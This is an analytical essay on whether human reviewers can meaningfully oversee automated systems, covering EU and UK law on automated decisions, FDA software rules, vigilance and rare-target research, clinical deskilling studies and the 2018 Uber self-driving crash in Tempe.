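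Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer, since a decision with enough human involvement falls outside the article. In guidance from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities tried to stop organisations from avoiding the rule with a nominal reviewer by requiring oversight to be more than "a token gesture".

The EU Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score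 led to refusal almost every time. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the applicant would have had trouble using Article 22 against either company, since SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender's decision was not fully automated.

The ruling makes it risky for a company to rely on an employee who nearly always follows a score. But frequent agreement is a weak test of whether a review is real, because the tool may just be very accurate. A better test would include known errors and count how many the reviewer catches.

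Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what does and does not qualify.

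The Act also makes the test matter less, because organisations can now make many significant decisions by automated means alone. They must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A company can therefore often replace the reviewer who sees every case with an appeal official who sees only contested ones.

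### Clinical software in the United States

In American law, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation can determine whether software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes some decision-support software out of the definition of a device, and so out of device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four criteria:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain other signals;
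- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- it supports or provides recommendations to health professionals;
- it enables those professionals to independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on them.

Software that recommends a drug may therefore be exempt if it shows the guideline and patient data behind the recommendation, but it is a device if the clinician can't review the basis for the recommendation. A tool that analyses X-rays is a device no matter how carefully a radiologist checks its findings.

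The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains how the agency applies the criteria. The 2022 version excluded software for urgent decisions from the exemption, partly because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time for an independent review. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its separate expectation that exempt software offer several options. It now intends not to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is reasonable, since adding inappropriate options would not help the clinician, but a single recommendation might be easier to accept without thinking.

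The fourth criterion concerns what clinicians are able to do, so a developer can satisfy it by giving them the basis of a recommendation, without evidence that they read it or that reading it helps them find errors. A developer doesn't need FDA clearance to sell exempt software, so the FDA has no occasion to ask before the sale what share of errors clinicians miss.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

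*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined how governments use the same idea. Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and followed up academic and news coverage of AI regulation. He also collected documents about two controversial kinds of American tool: risk assessments of criminal defendants, and a system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps officials decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. He found 41 documents that mandated human oversight or gave official guidance on it, of which 23 were laws or bills, eight gave policy guidance and ten concerned the American tools. He then sorted them by their central principle.

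| Requirement | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | An organisation can avoid the restriction by adding a nominal human |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human makes the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often use their discretion to make decisions worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's rule for high-impact decisions that use facial recognition | None of the documents defines "meaningful" |

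The survey is useful as a catalogue of what governments expect from reviewers, but its numbers are a poor guide to how common each requirement is around the world. Ten of the 14 documents on discretion concern the American tools, which Green chose because they were controversial. The survey also predates the SCHUFA ruling and the final AI Act.

Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that most people can't do what the policies expect of them. In London, police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges, by contrast, often reject recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead. Explaining an algorithm's output is a popular remedy, but it can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Some reviewers do better, and Green cites a study in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many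 of their tool's errors. Still, his evidence shows that a government shouldn't assume its own reviewers will succeed.

The second flaw is that oversight requirements make faulty tools seem acceptable and shift accountability from the people who chose them to the people who use them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion over sentences. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a tool that may only support sentences judges would have given anyway can't improve their sentencing.

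Green's example of shifted accountability comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief said the technology had not failed and blamed a "horrible investigation", though he also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but they had not chosen the system, and their chief and the system's vendors had more responsibility for its use.

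The claim about legitimacy is harder to establish than the claim about performance. Green shows officials and courts using human oversight to defend algorithms, but that doesn't prove they would have abandoned the algorithms without it. Some might have kept the algorithm without the human, roughly as Michigan's unemployment agency did with many of its fraud accusations. Green wants neither outcome, and argues that agencies should justify both the algorithm and its oversight with evidence before using them.

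### Effective oversight and who must prove it

Article 14 of the AI Act partly addresses Green's criticism, because it requires a system that people can oversee *effectively*. A provider can't comply just by adding an "approve" button and assigning someone to press it. If tests showed that competent reviewers missed most of a system's dangerous errors, the provider would have trouble calling the oversight effective, even if someone had reviewed every output.

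Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must prove that people can oversee it. It must complete a conformity assessment and prepare technical documentation, including an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 requires. Authorities can later demand evidence that the system complies. But for most of the stand-alone systems in the annex, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Independent bodies assess many medical devices and some biometric systems, but an employer buying recruitment software will usually depend on the provider's own judgement that a recruiter can oversee it.

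"Effectively" is also less demanding than it sounds, because Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate and much of it concerns what the system enables people to do. Reviewers can be aware of automation bias and still miss errors because of it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. A provider could give reviewers a clear warning, a good explanation and a working override button, and still not know how many errors they catch.

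Responsibility is also divided awkwardly between the provider and the deployer. The provider must show that people can oversee the system, but the deployer chooses those people and sets their workload. A provider might test its recruitment software with experts who have ten minutes for each application, then sell it to an employer whose recruiters have one minute. Article 26 requires the employer to support its recruiters and follow the provider's instructions, but doesn't expressly require it to measure how many errors the recruiters miss. If the instructions don't specify how much time each application needs, the provider's evidence could be sound and still reveal very little about the oversight applicants actually receive.

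## Why people who watch a reliable system miss its failures

When an automated driving system errs, the safety driver has to do five things to prevent a crash: attend to the road, notice something unusual, judge that it is a real fault, decide what to do and act in time. If a driver succeeds at each step 95% of the time, given success at the earlier ones, the chance of succeeding at all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The driver therefore misses about 23% of faults, more than twice the 10% failure rate that engineers usually allow for an operator responding to an alarm.

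Monitors often have no alarm to prompt them, and several of the five steps become harder when the system rarely fails.

### The decline of vigilance

In 1943, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why air force radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. His test used a blank clock face with a pointer that moved in short, equal steps. Participants watched it for two hours and had to respond whenever the pointer took a double-length step. Their performance declined after about half an hour, according to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*.

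Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review some 75 years of research and call it ubiquitous when people watch for occasional targets over long periods. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

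### Complacency while busy with something else

Mackworth's participants had one task and no automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people who supervised automation while doing other work. In a simplified flight simulation with four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engines for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

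After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When watching the engine was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people monitor automation badly when it behaves consistently and they have something else to do, but not the broader claim that people can't monitor automation.

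*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. They still did worse than people who did the whole job by hand.

The evidence is mixed on whether people miss failures because they trust the system too much. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. But people with less reliable aids often think the aid is worse than it is, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. Skitka's students did this too, and still missed about half of their aid's failures. They may have had better uses for their attention, since checking a gauge that is nearly always right meant looking away from the steering.

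Attention can also drift for reasons unrelated to reliability. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested the hypothesis that people daydream more when they supervise more reliable automation, but found no such link. The study had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. If the result holds, making a system less reliable would not keep the person monitoring it attentive.

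### Rare targets

A person looking straight at a fault may still decide that nothing is wrong. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the figures in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

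These experiments resemble a reviewer's work more than a monitor's. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. The reviewer can therefore look again, and Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that this removes most of the problem. In their account, people who rarely see a target get used to answering "nothing there" and press the key too quickly. When allowed to correct their last answer, participants caught many of their own mistakes.

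The objection probably explains some of the misses in simple laboratory tasks, but later researchers found the effect among trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which lists these findings, calls the effect stubborn. Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection rose only when they put short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare ones. This also caused more false alarms.

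Some kinds of target may be much rarer than targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players in a game about spotting illegal items found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly corrects an AI tool's spelling of drug names may therefore still miss the one dose that is ten times too high.

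### Sensitivity and the response criterion

In signal detection theory, a person can miss a fault because their sensitivity is low or because their response criterion is strict. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well they can tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The response criterion is how much evidence they require before calling something a fault. If their criterion becomes stricter while their sensitivity stays the same, they miss more faults and raise fewer false alarms.

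As targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them, mainly because they raise their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a consistent finding in earlier research.

The theory can also show how large the effect might be. Suppose each output gives the reviewer an impression of wrongness, which varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 1. Sound outputs average 0 on this scale and faulty ones average d′. The reviewer reports a fault whenever the impression exceeds a threshold k. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the error rates are:

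miss rate = Φ(k − d′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(k)

If a share p of the outputs is faulty and a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold that minimises the total harm is:

k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/(pR)]

As p falls, k rises. The table shows results for one reviewer who checks 100,000 outputs from each of three versions of an AI system, using invented values of d′ = 2.5 and R = 10.

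| Share of outputs that are faulty | Threshold k | Miss rate | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.21 | 10% | 980 of 10,000 | about 10,200 |
| 1% | 2.17 | 37% | 370 of 1,000 | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 72% | 72 of 100 | about 100 |

The stricter threshold in this example is the reviewer's best response to how rare the faults are and the consequences of each mistake, not a sign of carelessness. The improved system is also safer overall, since the number of missed faults falls from 980 to 72. But an analyst who applied the 10% miss rate measured with the original system to the improved one would expect only 10 missed faults, about a seventh of the true number.

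A company could keep the miss rate near 10% by persuading the reviewer that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. With the latest version, the reviewer would catch 89 of the 100 faults but would also raise more than 10,500 false alarms. Few employers would tolerate that for long. If each false alarm changed a correct output, the reviewer would also do far more damage than the AI.

People seem to learn how often faults occur, even though they don't calculate thresholds. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies, which found that people begin a watch expecting too many targets, then report fewer as they adjust to the true rate. This adjustment would also explain part of the vigilance decrement.

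How people learn the rate therefore matters. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells in which the rare-target effect appeared only when people learned whether their answers were right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even became more willing to report a target as targets became rarer. A reviewer who never finds out which outputs were wrong might shift less than the table suggests. A safety driver probably gets more feedback, since every uneventful mile is a sign that doing nothing was right.

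### What declines during a long watch

Researchers have argued since the early 1960s about whether the vigilance decrement comes from a loss of sensitivity or a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist, suspected a stricter criterion. Baddeley and Colquhoun supported him in 1969 with an experiment in which people looked for one slightly larger disk in a row of six. Correct detections and false alarms both tended to fall over time, while sensitivity did not change.

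In contrast, a later meta-analysis by See and colleagues examined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in the vast majority of conditions. Thomson and colleagues objected that many modern tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms even at the start. If people become more cautious on such tasks, their correct detections fall but their false alarms can't fall much further, and the standard formulas wrongly show a loss of sensitivity.

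People may also simply stop looking. The Tempe safety driver's glances away from the road were lapses of this kind, and neither good eyesight nor a sensible criterion helps during a lapse. When researchers reanalysed a large vigilance dataset with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence of them where earlier analysis had suggested a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think it is unwarranted to rule out sensitivity losses for all kinds of watch, and they don't expect a single explanation to cover every kind.

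This dispute matters to safety engineers because the remedies differ. A clearer display may improve sensitivity, and more experience of real faults may relax the criterion. A person who has stopped looking needs a break or something that brings their attention back.

### Bainbridge's argument about taking over

Noticing a fault is of little use if the person monitoring the system can't deal with it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes faults harder for people to deal with. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when something abnormal happens. People are bad at watching, and automation deprives them of the practice they need to take over.

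Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. The operator then has trouble telling whether the fault or their own handling is causing the swings. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than normal.

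Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information. She therefore wanted a reliable automatic response to any failure that develops within a few seconds. If designers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

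If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the company can hardly expect a person to verify each decision in real time. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may have no good basis for doing so.

Bainbridge overstated one premise when she wrote that people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth found that people's performance declined, and that breaks and feedback helped. But Bainbridge's main argument depends only on that decline, and it has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable without removing the ironies she described.

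### Evidence of skill loss among doctors

The best-known recent evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

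Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study can't establish that AI caused the fall of six percentage points in three months, because the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

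The results with AI assistance are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the 28.4% before AI was introduced, though the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Both rates would fall if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favor doctors' reliance on AI as the explanation for the lower unassisted rate, and suggest that this reliance could make AI look more helpful in trials than it is.

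A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
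|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval makes a lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret, because they were still learning and some did few procedures in the last phase.

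Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss might be temporary. AI may also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, although the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one.

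So rapid skill loss from AI is plausible but unproven. These studies also measured how well doctors find growths without help. None measured how often doctors catch the AI's mistakes, which a safety case must include.

### Why a fixed credit goes out of date

How often people miss a system's failures depends partly on how reliable the system is. As developers improve it, failures become rarer, and the people watching it are likely to expect them less and get less practice handling them. A company that measures its reviewers' miss rate only during a pilot will probably overstate their value as a safety barrier later.

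Testing reviewers on too many errors can make them look more reliable than they are. If a company uses test cases in which half contain errors, it may find a miss rate like the 7% in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, then see a rate closer to 30% in ordinary use. A realistic test needs errors to be about as rare as they are in ordinary use, which makes it slow and expensive.

An improvement to the system may also remove the crude mistakes and leave the plausible ones, which lowers the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) to the system's errors. In the last row of the worked example, lowering d′ from 2.5 to 1.5 raises the best-case miss rate from 72% to 99%. The reviewer then approves almost everything, which is the right choice under the example's assumptions about how much misses and false alarms matter.

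When faults are obvious, the rise can be small. If d′ is 5 in the same row, the reviewer misses only about 6% of faults, even though just one output in 1,000 is faulty. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She warned that a controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can correct it. A car that hands over control with a loud warning is easier to supervise than one that drifts slowly out of its lane.

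Simple tasks are another exception, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found when their participants only had to watch the engine. Broadbent also concluded that detection doesn't decline over a watch if the signal stays visible. Frequent practice helps too. Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with alarms throughout the day get plenty of experience in their normal work. Where alarms are rare, she suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. She thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, which is a problem for a company that bought it to save on staff.

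## The Tempe crash: how every other barrier was removed

On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel of a Volvo SUV that was driving itself around a fixed route in Tempe, Arizona. She had the kind of job Bainbridge warned about, because she had to take control within seconds if the SUV made a mistake. At 9:58 p.m. it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

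The automated driving system (ADS) was a prototype from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents but doesn't assign blame. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, the safety driver was the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. By March 2018 she was almost the only one, because Uber had switched off or removed some of the other barriers and had never properly set up the rest.

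### The last six seconds

The SUV carried radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The ADS used them to classify each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from that class and the object's tracking history, the series of positions where the sensors had detected it. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane.

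Whenever the ADS changed an object's class, it discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. A few successive positions would have shown that Herzberg was walking from the left side of the road towards the SUV's lane, but the ADS repeatedly reclassified her and lost this evidence each time. It predicted that she would stay still when it classed her as "other", and usually that she would either stay still or travel along the adjacent lane when it classed her as a vehicle or a bicycle.

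The ADS never classified her as a pedestrian, and even a correct classification might not have been enough. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only while it consistently classified them as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | ADS | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
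| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; class "vehicle", not in the SUV's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; class "other", stationary | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Class alternates between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted path alternates between stationary and along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Class "bicycle"; stationary at first, then travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
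| 1.5 | Class "other", partly in the SUV's lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Class "bicycle", fully in the SUV's path; too late to steer around her; one-second suppression of braking begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alert sounds; plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because Vasquez has taken the wheel | Starts to steer left |
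| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

When the sensors first detected Herzberg, the SUV was about 350 feet from her and travelling at 44 mph. Braking at about 0.2 g, a fifth of gravitational acceleration, would have stopped it in time. Uber allowed the ADS to brake at up to 0.71 g. The sensors detected her early enough and the brakes were strong enough, but the ADS didn't predict that she would cross.

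When avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than Uber's limits allowed, the ADS first suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. If the danger remained, the ADS braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the speed of impact.

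Uber added the pause because an unfinished system might brake violently for obstacles that weren't there. This was a real concern. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB did not attribute these collisions to false alarms. Uber's decision not to have the system brake hard after the pause is harder to defend, because by then the ADS had checked the hazard for a full second, and a slower impact would have given Herzberg a better chance.

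The NTSB found that the car gave Vasquez no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* describes it as alerting her when the suppression began. Uber's design required her to notice Herzberg without an alarm, though she could respond to one. Earlier in the same trip, she had taken control three seconds after the ADS sounded an alert because it was disengaging.

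### Volvo's warning and emergency braking

The SUV left Volvo's factory with a system that could warn the driver about pedestrians and cyclists and brake automatically. Uber set it to switch off whenever the ADS was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other. The brakes also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Streetsblog USA (2019) reports a similar explanation from Uber officials, who said Volvo had designed the car for a human driver.

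Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the SUV avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The ADS detected the emergency only 0.2 seconds after Volvo's system would have started braking, but it did not brake immediately.

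These results are somewhat optimistic because Volvo ran the simulation itself, assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and had Herzberg walk in a straight line at constant speed. The system's pedestrian detection was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the SUV was travelling slightly faster. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with the same model of car at the correct speed, and the car either avoided a moving dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Volvo's system would probably have saved Herzberg, or at least made the impact much less severe.

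Uber had a real technical problem, but it could have delayed testing on public roads until the problem was solved. It later solved the problem by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on priorities for the brakes, then resumed testing nine months after the crash. The NTSB objected that Uber had disabled Volvo's system without replacing its full capabilities.

### The second person in the car

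Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other sat beside them with a laptop, checked the planned path and recorded unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and assigned both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it run more cars. But according to techyes (2019), Vasquez told investigators that the change coincided with the arrival of a new chief executive and seemed "more a policy decision" than the result of technical progress.

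The second person was probably a safeguard and not a barrier under McLeod and Randle's strict definition, since their main task was to record events, often on a screen. They might not have seen Herzberg in time either. But the NTSB considered that a second person could notice hazards the driver missed and remind the driver to do the job properly. A colleague in the next seat would also have made it much harder for the driver to watch a phone. After the change, the driver was alone and occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

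### Camera checks and the missing safety manager

Each car had a camera pointed at the driver. Uber said its managers checked recordings at random, but it could not document how often, because it kept records only when a check found a violation. It also told the NTSB that checks were infrequent and usually happened only after someone reported a possible violation.

Uber encouraged safety drivers to report each other, but once each car carried only one person, hardly anyone could see a violation. Removing the second person therefore weakened the camera checks too, although the two measures would look independent in a hazard log. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

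The group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no background in safety management. The person who ran the test fleet was therefore also responsible for judging whether it was safe to halve the number of people in each car.

Uber had no formal safety plan either, though it argued that its policies, procedures and engineering practices together could count as one, according to techyes. But several of those practices depended on the safety driver. Suppressing the brakes was acceptable only if the driver would brake instead. Disabling Volvo's system removed a check on both the ADS and the driver, and removing the second person made the driver's job harder. A safety plan should have forced someone to consider these decisions together.

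The state didn't ask Uber to do so. Arizona required no application from companies that tested automated vehicles with a person inside. The governor set up an oversight committee in 2015, but IEEE Spectrum reports that it met only twice and decided that no further action was needed as long as companies obeyed existing rules.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much such decisions can matter. Suppose a safety driver misses 20% of the ADS's dangerous failures, and automatic braking independently fails to prevent harm in 30% of the cases that remain. A second person working independently would also miss 20%, but with high dependence misses 60% of what the driver misses. All three together let through 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 3.6% of the failures. The driver alone lets through 20%, more than five times as many. If working alone also raises the driver's miss rate to 40%, the driver lets through about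 11 times as many failures as all three together.

### What Vasquez was looking at

Vasquez had been on public roads for almost 39 minutes before the crash, and the SUV was moving for 31.5 of them. The NTSB analysed the recording from the camera facing her and found that she spent 34% of the moving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the SUV hit Herzberg on its next lap. At 45 mph, a car travels about a third of a mile in that time. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

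She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash. The evidence contradicts most of this. About 15 minutes before the drive, the camera recorded her taking a phone from her backpack and putting it in the bottom of the console, below the tablet. The tablet's data show that she did not touch it during the last 19 minutes and that it displayed nothing requiring a response. Records from a streaming service show that her account played a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

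The driver was streaming *The Voice*, a singing competition. *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming 'The Voice' on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018) reports that Tempe police thought she looked up only half a second before impact, while the NTSB put it at about one second. She denied using her phone when investigators interviewed her, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine.

The camera could not see the phone once it was in the console, and the streaming record shows only that a programme was playing, so the evidence does not prove that she was watching it. The direction of her gaze makes the phone the most likely explanation and the tablet an unlikely one. Which device it was hardly matters for estimating risk, because she wasn't watching the road in either case, but it matters a great deal for judging her conduct, since using the tablet was part of her job and using a phone was forbidden.

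### What an attentive driver could have done

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. When the ADS first detected her, the SUV was finishing a bend, where drivers tend to look along their own lane, so even a careful driver might not have seen her yet. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact. The SUV needed 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking, so the NTSB calculated that a driver had to start braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend, or within 3.5 seconds of the ADS's first detection.

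The NTSB's assumption seems slightly too strict. At full braking the SUV needed about 70 feet to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds at its original speed. A driver could therefore have braked nearly a second later than the NTSB assumed, allowing for the time brakes take to reach full force. Even by this calculation, Vasquez had almost no time to react, because she looked up about one second before impact.

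Visibility was not the main obstacle. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same SUV towards an officer standing with a bicycle near Herzberg's path, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. This was easier than in the crash, because the test car was travelling at 5 mph and the driver knew what to look for. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that the streetlights lit the road well enough, and that it was considerably brighter than it appears in the dashcam video.

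A more serious problem is that Vasquez had to make a decision that an ordinary driver does not. A safety driver who sees someone in the road has to decide whether the car is about to brake on its own. Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene in such a situation only if a collision was imminent, and not just because the ADS had misjudged an object. Making that decision would use up some of the 2 to 4 seconds. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls both the police and NTSB reports severely flawed, and criticises the police for ignoring how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive. An attentive safety driver would still probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but with less time to spare than the estimate suggests.

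### What Uber could have known

Uber knew that its safety drivers sometimes used phones. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a magazine feature about Vasquez, describes a poster in the company's garage of a driver looking down at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found that 18 safety drivers had broken its phone policy. The policy listed phone use among the offences that led to dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine of the drivers and retrained the other nine.

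The number 18 isn't a reliable measure of how common phone use was, because Uber rarely checked the recordings and usually did so only after receiving a report. The true number of offenders may have been much higher. A manager could have checked by taking a random sample of recordings and counting how often drivers looked away. Almost any few minutes of the recording from the night of the crash would have revealed the problem with Vasquez, though nobody knows whether her earlier drives looked the same.

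Uber's other information about her was reassuring but had little to do with her attention. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had never received a reprimand. Uber had also given her an award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

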